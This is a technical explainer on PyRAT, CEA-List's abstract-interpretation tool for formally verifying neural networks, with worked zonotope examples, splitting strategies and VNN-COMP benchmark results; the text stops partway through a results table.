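# PyRAT: verifying neural networks with abstract interpretation at CEA-List

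## What PyRAT is and what it proves

PyRAT (Python Reachability Assessment Tool) is a program for proving facts about neural networks. A user gives it a trained network, a set of possible inputs and a limit on the outputs, and PyRAT tries to prove that every input in the set leads to an output within the limit. This is called formal verification. It yields a mathematical proof, whereas ordinary testing yields a pass rate on the cases someone thought to try. Engineers have used formal verification on critical software for decades, but neural networks are a newer target and harder to verify, because no programmer writes them line by line and the numbers that training produces mean almost nothing to a human reader.

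A team at CEA-List, a research institute of the French atomic and alternative energies commission (CEA), began work on PyRAT in 2019. CEA's *PyRAT sails in to verify your neural networks* reports that the developers had found it hard to link some existing tools to their own networks, and that they wanted verification to become a routine part of building a network. PyRAT is written in Python but analyses the network itself, usually from a file in the standard ONNX format, and not the Python code around it. CEA's *Reliable neural network AIs, guaranteed* (2022) is therefore slightly imprecise when it presents PyRAT as an adaptation to Python of the principle behind Frama-C, CEA-List's existing analyser for C programs. The tool is closed source, with a free academic licence for research and teaching.

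*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) gives the fullest account of the tool. Augustin Lemesle and Tristan Le Gall are research engineers at CEA-List. Julien Lehmann was also a research engineer there in 2025 and stayed on the team after moving to the software company OCamlPro. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists two more members for 2026, Serge Durand and Sasha Cuau, both at CEA-List. Durand came to PyRAT as an intern in 2021 and then wrote a doctoral thesis, *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (2025), which supplied one of the tool's methods for splitting hard problems. Cuau spoke at Inria's *SAIF Days 2026* about certifying transformers, the type of network behind large language models. *The Fourth International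 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists Zakaria Chihani, who co-supervised Durand's thesis, as a member of the PyRAT team. Chihani started and leads the work on AI safety at CEA-List's Safety and Security Lab. Samuel Akinwande, a past contributor, co-wrote *Closing the Loop* (2026) and now studies feedback systems, in which a network steers a machine and then reacts to the result.

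Public money has paid for much of the work on PyRAT. The French state supported it through the France 2030 programme and the DeepGreen project. European funds came through the research projects SPARTA and TRUMPET and the European Defence Fund project AINCEPTION.

### Networks, and what testing leaves open

A neural network is a function N that turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers. It does so in layers. A linear layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds fixed numbers. Between the linear layers sits a non-linear step, most often the ReLU, which replaces every negative number by zero and leaves the others alone: ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). With two linear layers the whole network is

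N(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · x + b₁) + b₂

where training has fixed the weights W₁ and W₂ and the added numbers b₁ and b₂. Without the ReLUs the chain would collapse into a single linear layer. With them, the network bends at every point where some ReLU switches between passing its input on and blocking it.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses an example network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, a ReLU is applied to each, and the last layer adds the results. For the input (0.5, 0.5), the first layer gives 1 and 0, the ReLUs leave both unchanged, and the output is 1.

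A tester can run such a network on many inputs and look for bad answers, but can't try every input because the inputs form a continuum. A network with five inputs needs ten billion runs to cover a grid of a hundred values per input, and the grid still has gaps. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and trying only the darkest and brightest value of each would take a number of runs with 925 digits. The tester also can't assume that the network behaves sensibly between the samples. CEA-List notes that researchers showed as early as 2014 that changing an image too slightly for the eye to notice could alter a network's output.

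### Two kinds of property

PyRAT therefore works with sets. Let X be a set of inputs, Y a set of acceptable outputs, and N(X) the set of all outputs that the network produces from X. The property holds exactly when

N(X) ⊆ Y

that is, when every output from X lies in Y. A single input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample, and it settles the matter the other way.

The user has to supply X and Y, which is harder than it looks. Ideally, one would verify that the network gives the right answer on every input. Lemesle and colleagues point out that nobody can write that property down, because anyone who could define the right answer for all inputs wouldn't need the network. In practice, people verify narrower properties.

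When a network's inputs are physical quantities, the user can specify how it must behave over a whole region of inputs. Such a requirement is called a functional property, and the standard examples concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which presented an early verifier, studied a prototype made of 45 neural networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles describing the geometry of the encounter, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the one with the lowest score is selected.

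Katz and colleagues defined ten properties for these networks. Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the drone:

- Inputs X: distance at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres), own speed at least 1145 feet per second, intruder speed at most 60 feet per second, any angles.
- Outputs Y: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500.

The idea is that a drone in this position has no reason to turn, so the score for carrying on should stay low. This is a weak requirement, because a score below 1500 need not be the lowest of the five, and a network could satisfy property 1 and still order a turn. For ACAS Xu, one can make the stronger requirement that the network's decision agree everywhere with a complete lookup table of correct advisories, but few networks come with such a table.

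For images and sound, the usual substitute is local robustness. Take one input x₀ and a size of change ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε: argmaxᵢ N(x′)ᵢ = argmaxᵢ N(x₀)ᵢ

The left-hand condition means that no single input value, such as the brightness of one pixel, changes by more than ε. The argmax is the position of the highest output, which is the class the network assigns. So X is a small box around x₀, and Y is the set of outputs that give the same class as x₀. For a network that predicts a quantity, the user instead sets a limit on how much the prediction may change.

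### What local robustness leaves out

A proof of local robustness covers only changes up to a given size around one input. Even after a hundred such proofs, the next image from the camera will almost certainly fall outside the regions they cover, which is why Athavale and colleagues call the assurance partial. They work on global robustness, which compares all pairs of nearby inputs on which the network is confident. Checking this takes far more computation. Earlier verifiers for global robustness could handle networks with about 15 ReLUs, and Athavale and colleagues' method can handle up to 500.

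The formula also compares the network's answers on altered images with its own answer on the original. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and still does so under every small change to the image, is locally robust at that image. The user has to check separately that the original answer was right.

A safety engineer wants to state a property more like "if there is a pedestrian in the image, the network detects one". Here X would have to be the set of all pixel combinations that show a pedestrian, and nobody can yet write that set down. Lemesle and colleagues treat this as an open problem that simulators or image generators may one day solve. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), also at CEA-List, complain that progress in the field has been mostly in local robustness, and that slightly more complex properties, such as ones involving several networks, are still difficult.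 CEA-List's *Verification of neural networks*, a summary of work in which Lemesle took part, finds the usual test problems "far removed from the needs of industrial end-users". In 2026 PyRAT gained support for VNN-LIB 2.0, a language for writing properties that can involve several networks at once. This helps with relations between networks, but not with defining the set of images that show a pedestrian.

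CEA-List's *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition*, published in June 2025, says that PyRAT can verify that a network for recognising road signs "will still work as intended in rain or low light". The article adds that requirements in general must be expressible in mathematical formulae. How far does the claim hold under that condition?

Low light can be partly expressed as a property. Suppose that dimming multiplies every pixel of a photograph by the same factor s, between 0.5 and 1. A user can put one extra linear layer in front of the network that turns s into the dimmed photograph. X is then the interval from 0.5 to 1, which gives a valid property. Plain local robustness would not work here. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, halving the light moves a white pixel by 0.5, so ε would have to be 0.5, and a box of that size around any photograph contains the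 same uniform grey image. A network gives that image only one answer, so it cannot be robust at photographs of two different signs if it tells them apart.

Real dusk also brings sensor noise, faded colours and glare from headlamps. Rain is harder still, because no agreed formula describes drops on the lens, streaks and reflections. Until someone supplies one, PyRAT has no X to analyse. With a formula, the proof will hold only for the rain it describes, and measurements will be needed to check whether real rain resembles it.

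### From exact answers to safe ones

Even when X and Y are settled, computing N(X) exactly takes a lot of computation because of the ReLUs. If one fixes whether each ReLU passes its input on or blocks it, the network becomes linear and standard methods handle it quickly. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs of one small ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method whose worst-case running time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the network. Their verifier was still practical because many ReLUs don't matter for a given property.

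PyRAT avoids the exact computation by using abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analyzing ordinary programs. Abstract interpretation replaces a complicated set with a simpler one that contains it, and then computes only with simple sets.

The choice of simple sets, such as boxes, is the abstract domain. An abstraction function α takes any set S to a description in the domain, for instance the lowest and highest value of each variable. A concretisation function γ goes back, from the description to all the points that fit it. The two must match in such a way that nothing gets lost: S ⊆ γ(α(S)). Each layer Nⱼ of the network then needs a safe version Nⱼ♯ that works on descriptions. Safe means that for every description A,

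Nⱼ(γ(A)) ⊆ γ(Nⱼ♯(A))

so that the new description covers everything the real layer could produce from the old one.

The guarantee for the whole network follows one layer at a time. The description α(X) covers every input in X. If a description covers all actual values before a layer, the safe version of that layer gives one that covers all actual values after it. The last description therefore covers every actual output, so N(X) ⊆ γ(N♯(α(X))), where N♯ is the chain of safe layers. If this larger set fits inside Y, then so does N(X). Lemesle and colleagues note that the argument needs only a safe version of each layer. It therefore works for zonotopes, the sets PyRAT mostly uses, even though they lack some of the structure in the original theory.

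The small network with two inputs shows the loss of precision. Over the whole input set, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and x₁ − x₂ between −1 and 1. The ReLUs leave the first range unchanged and reduce the second to between 0 and 1. Adding the ranges gives an output between 0 and 3, but the real maximum is 2. An output of 3 would require x₂ to be 1 in the sum and 0 in the difference, and an analysis that keeps only separate ranges cannot rule that out.

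### The four verdicts

PyRAT ends every analysis with one of four verdicts.

- **True**: the property holds.
- **False**: the property fails, and PyRAT returns a counterexample.
- **Unknown**: the analysis finished without settling the question.
- **Timeout**: the time limit ran out first.

For the small network, PyRAT answers True to the property that the output never exceeds 3, because the computed range stays within that limit. The property that the output never exceeds 1.5 is false, since the input (1, 0) gives 2. An over-approximation is poor at finding such counterexamples because the computed set may contain outputs the network never produces. PyRAT therefore also runs the original network on random inputs and on adversarial attacks, which are inputs built to cause errors. It can also answer False when the entire computed output set lies outside Y, because then any input is a counterexample.

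The property that the output never exceeds 2 is true, but the computed range runs up to 3, so a single analysis with ranges returns Unknown. Unknown can mean that the network is unsafe or that the sets were too coarse, and the user cannot tell which from the verdict alone.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Lemesle and colleagues use the term "correct", and they also require that any property reported as False really is false. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered Unknown would be sound. The theory assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. On an ordinary processor, PyRAT can round every bound outwards so that the true value stays within the bounds. It cannot do this on a graphics processor, which large networks need for speed, so proofs run there do not account for rounding errors.

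A verifier is complete if, given unlimited time, it always reaches True or False. One pass through the network is not enough for this, so PyRAT splits the problem into cases, which makes it complete for ReLU networks. In the example, if x₁ − x₂ is negative, the second ReLU gives 0 and the output is x₁ + x₂. Otherwise the output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂), or 2x₁. Neither exceeds 2, so the Unknown becomes True. With enough splits, every ReLU becomes a linear step, which zonotopes represent exactly. In their entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the developers claim completeness only for ReLU-based networks. For a network built on smooth curves such as the sigmoid, an Unknown may remain however long the program runs.

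## How PyRAT represents sets of values

PyRAT offers several abstract domains, and the choice among them affects both the cost of an analysis and how often it ends in Unknown. A network with a single input is enough to compare them. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and it adds two ReLUs:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂

When x is positive, h₁ equals x and h₂ is zero. When x is negative, h₁ is zero and h₂ equals −x. So y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. The property to prove is y ≤ 1.5.

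### Boxes

A box stores the lowest and highest value of each variable. A few rules of interval arithmetic carry these values through a network:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- −[a, b] = [−b, −a]
- λ · [a, b] = [λa, λb] if λ ≥ 0, and [λb, λa] otherwise
- [a, b] · [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd
- f([a, b]) = [f(a), f(b)] for any increasing function f, such as the ReLU

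For a linear layer, PyRAT separates the positive weights from the negative ones. It computes the lower output bound by combining the positive weights with the lower input bounds and the negative weights with the upper ones, and does the reverse for the upper output bound. The analysis takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network once.

In the example, x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], so h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0, 1] and y lies in [0, 2]. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the verdict is Unknown. As with the two-input network, the range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats each value separately. An output of 2 would need x to be both 1 and −1. Lemesle and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which x lies in [−1, 1] and interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−2, 2], although the answer is always 0. Real networks mix the same inputs in every layer, so the loss of precision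 accumulates.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope writes each variable as a centre plus weighted noise symbols:

xᵢ = βᵢ + αᵢ₁e₁ + … + αᵢₘeₘ, with every eⱼ in [−1, 1]

Variables can share a symbol, which preserves the relations between them. If x = e₁, then x − x = e₁ − e₁ = 0. PyRAT builds the first zonotope from the input box by giving each input its own symbol, so a variable in [l, u] becomes (u + l)/2 + ((u − l)/2)·e. Adding up the sizes of the weights gives the range of xᵢ, from βᵢ − Σⱼ|αᵢⱼ| to βᵢ + Σⱼ|αᵢⱼ|. Linear layers only add and scale, so zonotopes pass through them without loss.

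The ReLU needs more care. If its input range [l, u] is entirely positive, the output equals the input, and if the range is entirely negative, the output is 0. An unstable ReLU, with l < 0 < u, has a kink that no single linear formula can follow. PyRAT encloses it in a slanted strip. The upper edge is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u), which has slope a = u/(u − l). The lower edge is the parallel line through the origin. The vertical distance between the two is b = −ul/(u − l), so ReLU(x) always lies between ax and ax + b. One new noise symbol covers everything in between:

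ReLU♯(x) = ax + b/2 + (b/2)·e_new

Any other slope would need a wider strip. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both ReLUs, which makes a and b both ½:

h₁ = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂
h₂ = 0.25 − 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃
y = 0.5 + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃

The e₁ terms cancel, so y lies in [0, 1] and PyRAT can answer True. This range happens to be exact, but for the two-input network of the previous section, whose true maximum is 2, zonotopes only lower the computed maximum from 3 to 2.5.

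### Curves, whole numbers and products

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), is an S-shaped curve with no straight piece. PyRAT draws the line between the curve's two end points, finds where the curve strays furthest above and below it, and places a strip of the same slope around both extremes. For x in [−1, 1] the slope is about 0.231 and the curve strays from the line by a little over 0.007. With the error rounded up, this gives

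sigmoid♯(x) = 0.5 + 0.231x + 0.008e_new

This strip is far thinner than the ReLU's. But every sigmoid adds a noise symbol, however narrow its input range, while a ReLU adds none if its input range does not cross zero.

Some networks, such as Airbus's integer-valued ones, round values to whole numbers. Rounding to the nearest integer moves a number by at most a half, so x + 0.5e_new covers the result. For rounding down, the formula is x − 0.5 + 0.5e_new. If the whole input range rounds to one integer, the output is that integer and needs no new symbol.

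Transformers require a harder operation because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and the product of two zonotopes contains products of noise symbols. The standard remedy keeps the linear part and covers the rest with one new symbol, whose weight is the total noise weight of the first factor times that of the second. This can be imprecise. For x = e₁, x² becomes a new symbol ranging over [−1, 1], although a square is never negative.

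In September 2025, Lemesle and colleagues wrote that they had only begun their work on transformers. The developers list transformers among the supported networks in their 2026 competition entry, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce. The competition's transformers are tiny compared with language models. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes two image classifiers with two or three layers and around 70,000 parameters each. Their designers replaced the usual layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity computed from the input, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear step after training.

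### Merging noise symbols

Each unstable ReLU adds a symbol, and the computation an operation requires grows at least in proportion to the number of variables times the number of symbols. To limit this growth, PyRAT can cap the number of symbols by merging some of them. One safe way is to give each variable its own new symbol, whose weight is the sum of the absolute values of the weights it replaces.

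The price depends on the moment. Once only y remains in the example, merging e₂ and e₃ into one symbol gives y = 0.5 + 0.5e₄, with the same range as before. Merging one layer earlier ruins the proof. If one symbol replaces e₁ and e₂ in h₁, and another replaces e₁ and e₃ in h₂, then

h₁ = 0.25 + 0.75e₄, h₂ = 0.25 + 0.75e₅

and y lies in [−1, 2], which is worse than the box. The shared e₁ was what made the proof work. PyRAT has several heuristics for choosing which symbols to merge, and the user can tune them to the network.

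### Constrained zonotopes

The strip around a ReLU contains values that the ReLU cannot produce. In the example, e₁ = e₂ = −1 gives h₁ = −0.5, and no ReLU is ever negative. A constrained zonotope rules out such values with linear inequalities that the noise symbols must satisfy. For each unstable ReLU, PyRAT adds two: the output is at least 0, and the output is at least the input. For h₁ they read

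0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂ ≥ 0 (h₁ ≥ 0)
0.25 − 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂ ≥ 0 (h₁ ≥ x)

They cut the strip down to a triangle, which is the smallest convex shape that contains this stretch of the ReLU's graph.

Adding up weights no longer gives the tightest range, because some combinations of symbols are now forbidden. Finding the lowest value of h₁ has become an optimisation problem. Lemesle and colleagues decided against an off-the-shelf solver, partly because solvers struggle as the constraints multiply and partly because many of them ignore rounding errors. They use Lagrange multipliers instead. Take a constraint g ≥ 0 and any number λ ≥ 0. Wherever the constraint holds, λg is not negative, and so

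h₁ ≥ h₁ − λg

The right-hand side is an ordinary expression in the noise symbols, so its minimum without the constraint is its centre minus the sum of the absolute values of its weights. h₁ can never go below that minimum. If g is h₁, the right-hand side is (1 − λ)h₁. Setting λ to 0 gives the old lower bound of −0.5, setting it to 1 gives the true minimum of 0, and setting it to 2 gives −1, which is a poor bound but still valid.

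The same argument works for many constraints at once. If constraint k reads bₖ + Σⱼ Aₖⱼeⱼ ≥ 0, then every choice of non-negative multipliers gives a variable with centre β and weights αⱼ the lower bound

β − Σₖ λₖbₖ − Σⱼ |αⱼ − Σₖ λₖAₖⱼ|

The best multipliers give the exact minimum of the constrained zonotope. PyRAT searches for them by gradient ascent, a step-by-step method like the one used to train neural networks. It can stop the search at any point and still have a sound bound, though the bound may be less precise.

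The new constraints raise the lower bound of a ReLU's output, so they help most where a later layer subtracts that output. For an output of 1 − h₁, a plain zonotope allows values up to 1.5, while a constrained one allows values only up to 1. The constraints don't lower the computed maximum of 2.5 for the two-input network, because that network adds its ReLU outputs and the triangle has the same upper edge as the strip.

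### Hybrid zonotopes

To get from 2.5 to 2, the analysis has to treat the two straight pieces of the ReLU separately. A hybrid zonotope does this with extra noise symbols that can only be −1 or 1. Each setting of these binary symbols gives a constrained zonotope, possibly empty, and the hybrid zonotope is the union of these. It can exactly represent a ReLU or any other piecewise linear function.

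The one-input example has two ReLUs and so four settings. One gives y = x for x from 0 to 1, another gives y = −x for x from −1 to 0, and the other two contain only the point x = 0. Together they give exactly the range [0, 1] for y.

A layer of d ReLUs adds 4d ordinary symbols, d binary symbols and 3d equations, so the description stays compact instead of doubling in size with every ReLU. Finding the highest output is harder because it requires searching through the settings of the binary symbols. PyRAT passes this task to a solver for mixed-integer linear programming, which handles linear problems where some variables must take one of a few fixed values. The number of ReLU combinations is still exponential, as in the exact computation. A good solver can discard many of them at once, but so far this approach works only for small networks. Its practical advantage is that a user can build the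 exact description once and reuse it for several input sets.

### Several domains at once

A finer domain can sometimes give looser bounds than a coarser one. For h₁, the plain zonotope gives [−0.5, 1], while the box gives [0, 1]. PyRAT therefore runs boxes alongside the other domains by default and intersects the results. If the next layer applied another ReLU to h₁, the zonotope's range alone would make that ReLU look unstable, and the analysis would add a noise symbol for it. The intersected range shows that h₁ is never negative, so the ReLU would leave it unchanged.

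PyRAT's selection of domains has changed over the years. *CAISAR* (Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues, 2022), which presents a CEA-List platform for running several verifiers, lists three main domains for PyRAT: intervals with symbolic relations, zonotopes, and DeepPoly, which bounds each neuron by one linear expression from below and one from above. Constrained zonotopes are mentioned in the PyRAT entry in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), but not in the entry in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*. By 2026 the developers' summary listed only zonotopic domains, although in 2025 PyRAT still had a version of DeepPoly, along with polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of noise symbols.

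### Rewriting the network first

Before analyzing a network, PyRAT simplifies it in ways that don't change whether the property holds. For instance, it can remove a final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, when the property only concerns which score is highest.

It can also add a layer. Suppose the property is y₀ ≤ y₁ and the analysis has arrived at

y₀ = 3e₀ + 2e₁ − 2
y₁ = e₀ + 2e₁

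The separate bounds are [−7, 3] for y₀ and [−3, 3] for y₁. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove the property. But y₀ − y₁ equals 2e₀ − 2, which lies in [−4, 0], so the property holds. PyRAT therefore adds a linear layer that computes the difference, then checks whether the result can be positive. Local robustness can be checked the same way, with one difference for each other class.

For their 2026 entry, the developers used such shared symbols to handle properties that relate several inputs or several networks. Sharing the input symbols isn't always enough to decide these properties. For example, if two copies of the one-input network receive the same x and the analysis applies the ReLU rule separately in each, the outputs carry different new symbols. The analysis then bounds their difference by [−1, 1], although the true difference is always 0.

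Another rewriting concerns max-pooling, a layer that keeps the largest value in each small patch of an image. The earlier tool DNNV replaced it with ReLUs:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b)

The last two terms always add up to b, but an abstract analysis doesn't see that. For b in [−1, 1] they are h₁ − h₂ from the example, or e₁ + 0.25e₂ − 0.25e₃, with a range of [−1.5, 1.5]. PyRAT uses the shorter form

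max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b

which avoids this error and two of the three ReLUs.

### Rounding errors

Computers store numbers with finitely many binary digits, so even 0.1 has no exact representation (Tsao and Talbot, 2026, *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*). In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the next number the format can hold is 16,777,218. A verifier that rounded an upper bound down like this could report a false property as proved.

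PyRAT's outward rounding prevents this. In the floating-point sound mode, the sum above becomes the range from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218. The method of multipliers works well with this rounding because any non-negative multiplier is valid. Rounding errors made during the search therefore don't make the result unsound, and only the final bound needs careful rounding.

The sound mode takes extra time, and users can switch it off. It also occasionally makes a proof fail. In the one-input example, the zonotope's upper bound is exactly 1, so it proves y ≤ 1 with no margin. In a trained network, where weights are rarely round numbers, outward rounding could raise such a bound just above the limit and change the result from True to Unknown.

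The sound mode is unavailable on a graphics processor because PyRAT cannot change the direction of rounding there. Without this mode, rounding errors are unlikely to overturn a proof if the computed bound clears the limit by a wide margin, but the analysis doesn't measure how large the errors have become. The developers limited their claim of floating-point soundness to ordinary processors in their 2023 and 2026 competition entries, but not in their 2024 entry. To judge whether a PyRAT proof accounts for rounding errors, readers need to know which processor ran the analysis and whether the sound mode was on.

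Even then, the theorem is about the network as a mathematical function. The deployed network also rounds, in ways that depend on its software and chip. Ladner and colleagues describe the trouble this caused in the competition. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input of a counterexample must meet the stated limits exactly. A counterexample whose output misses by no more than 0.0001 still earns points, but no longer counts against a tool that proved the property. The organisers also fixed the version of the software that runs the networks, but acknowledge that another implementation could still change the verdict in borderline cases.

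## How PyRAT splits hard problems, and how well it performs

When a single pass through the network returns Unknown, PyRAT can split the problem into smaller ones and analyse each separately, a method known as branch and bound. Every split adds analyses, and a badly chosen one adds them with no benefit, so whether a run finishes in time depends largely on where PyRAT splits.

### The search for a counterexample

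Splitting is wasted effort if the property is false and a counterexample is easy to find. PyRAT therefore tries random points and adversarial attacks before the first analysis. A typical attack starts from some input and changes it step by step to bring the output closer to violating the property.

The one-input network of the previous section, whose output y is the absolute value of x, shows the difference between random sampling and an attack that follows the slope. The property y ≤ 0.999 is false, but only inputs within 0.001 of −1 or 1 violate it, so a random point has a one in a thousand chance of being a counterexample. An attack that follows the slope uphill finds one from any starting point except 0. In a real network, following the slope can end at a point that still satisfies the property, so a failed search doesn't prove that the property holds.

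PyRAT continues searching for counterexamples as it splits the input box. Each smaller box gives it a new region to search and a tighter computed output set, which may fall entirely outside the limit, refuting the property. On the ACAS Xu networks, Lemesle and colleagues refuted 13 properties with a single pass and 47 with splitting.

### Cutting the input set

For the property y ≤ 1.5 on the same network, boxes gave the range [0, 2] for y, so the verdict was Unknown. Cutting the input range at x = 0 gives tighter bounds. For x between 0 and 1, the first ReLU gives a value in [0, 1] and the second gives 0, so y lies in [0, 1]. For x between −1 and 0, the first ReLU gives 0 and the second gives a value in [0, 1], so y again lies in [0, 1]. The two halves cover all inputs, so even boxes now prove the property.

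In general, PyRAT proceeds as follows:

1. Put the whole input box on a list.
2. Take a box off the list and analyse it.
3. If the verdict is False, stop. The box is part of the original input set, so the original property is false too.
4. If the verdict is True, discard the box. If it is Unknown, choose one input, cut its range into k equal parts and put the k new boxes on the list.
5. Go back to step 2. If the list is empty, the property is true.

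The difficult part is choosing the input in step 4. PyRAT uses a rule called ReCIPH, which Durand, Lemesle and three co-authors published in 2022. It gives input i, with range [lᵢ, uᵢ], the score

scoreᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · (uᵢ − lᵢ)

where αᵢⱼ is the influence of input i on output j. PyRAT gets the influence from the abstract domain, since a zonotope still contains the noise symbols of the inputs when it reaches the output. A wide input with no influence scores low, and so does an influential input whose range is already narrow.

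The network with two inputs between 0 and 1, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows the rule at work. Its zonotope output is

1.25 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃

where e₁ and e₂ belong to x₁ and x₂, and e₃ comes from the unstable ReLU. The two inputs have equal ranges, but x₁ has three times the influence, so PyRAT cuts x₁. Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 2. With x₁ below 0.5, the computed maximum falls from 2.5 to about 1.67, which settles that half. The other half still reaches 2.33. Cutting x₂ would have left both halves undecided, at 2.17 and 2.33.

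Further cuts bring the bound closer to 2 but never down to it, because the ReLU stays unstable in the box at the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1. However small that box becomes, it contains points where x₁ − x₂ is negative and points where it is positive. The splitting would end if the limit were 2.1. Input splitting therefore needs some margin between the true maximum output and the limit.

### Fixing the sign of a ReLU

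The other kind of cut, which splits on an unstable ReLU, avoids this trouble at the corner. PyRAT analyses the network twice, once assuming the ReLU's input is negative and once assuming it is positive. The ReLU outputs 0 in the first case and passes its input on in the second. Both are linear, so neither needs a new noise symbol. For the two-input network in the first section, this split gives a proof with two analyses, while no number of input cuts is enough.

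PyRAT also records the assumption as a constraint on the noise symbols, which can help elsewhere in the network. In the one-input network, assuming that x is positive means e₁ ≥ 0. Then −x cannot be positive, so the second ReLU must output 0, and a single split resolves both ReLUs.

PyRAT's completeness on ReLU networks rests on this kind of split, because fixing every sign leaves only linear steps. But n unstable ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, so in practice PyRAT has to reach a proof long before it has fixed them all. It ranks the candidates by

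γ = (δ₊ + δ₋) · α

Here α is the ReLU's influence on the output, which PyRAT reads from the noise symbol that the ReLU added, while δ₊ and δ₋ measure how much fixing the ReLU as positive or negative changes it. The estimate is quick to compute, but Lemesle and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores knock-on effects, such as the one on the second ReLU in the example above. They plan to improve it.

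### Few inputs or many

Lemesle and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of problems from VNN-COMP, the annual international competition of neural network verifiers. The first, LinearizeNN, concerns a controller that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The controller has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the line, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The set's 60 properties require the controller to stay close to a simpler linear model. The second set, ACAS Xu, has 186 problems with five inputs each. The third tests the local robustness of a network with 2.5 million parameters at 100 images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The time limits per problem were 60, 116 and 100 seconds respectively. Each run used a single processor thread, and the CIFAR-100 runs also used a graphics processor.

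Each cell gives the number of properties proved, refuted and left undecided:

| Method | LinearizeNN | ACAS Xu | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes, one pass | 3 / 0 / 57 | 4 / 13 / 169 | 0 / 12 / 88 |
| Constrained zonotopes, one pass | 10 / 0 / 50 | 42 / 13 / 131 | 8 / 12 / 80 |
| Zonotopes, input splitting | 58 / 2 / 0 | 133 / 45 / 8 | not reported |
| Constrained zonotopes, input splitting | 58 / 2 / 0 | 138 / 47 / 1 | 8 / 12 / 80 |
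| Constrained zonotopes, ReLU splitting | 19 / 0 / 41 | 83 / 42 / 61 | 32 / 12 / 56 |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 11 / 0 / 49 | 22 / 14 / 150 | all timed out |

With four or five inputs, a few cuts in each direction produce small boxes in which most ReLUs are stable. Input splitting settled all 60 LinearizeNN problems in about two minutes total. On the same problems, ReLU splitting had to handle up to 500 unstable ReLUs and had proved only 19 properties after 42 minutes.

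For photographs, however, ReLU splitting works better than input splitting. A CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 inputs, and each input split halves the range of one colour value in one pixel, which barely affects the output. Input splitting ran for more than two hours and settled no more images than a single pass. A ReLU usually depends on many pixels, so fixing its sign restricts many of them at once. ReLU splitting raised the number of proofs from 8 to 32, although 56 images remained undecided.

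Constrained zonotopes are a finer domain than plain zonotopes and need fewer splits, but each analysis takes longer, so the better choice depends on the problem. On LinearizeNN, plain zonotopes finished sooner (123 seconds against 192), while on the harder ACAS Xu problems constrained zonotopes were faster and settled 185 of 186. Hybrid zonotopes did best on a smaller industrial network, but here they produced more binary choices than the solver could work through in time.

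Ladner and colleagues explain that the designers of the CIFAR-100 set first removed the images that a basic version of a rival method could verify, so the 32 proofs out of 100 are not a success rate for ordinary photographs. However, the proofs ran on a graphics processor, so they don't account for rounding errors.

### The competition

VNN-COMP compares PyRAT with other tools under common rules. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and an Unknown or a timeout earns none. The organisers then rescale the points for each set of problems so that the best tool gets 100, which gives a set of 18 problems the same weight as one of 1,080.

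PyRAT came third in 2023 and second in 2024, according to Lemesle and colleagues, and third again in 2025 and 2026. The winner in all four years was α,β-CROWN, from a team now led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The top four in the main track of 2026 were:

| Tool | Score | Problems solved, of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 |
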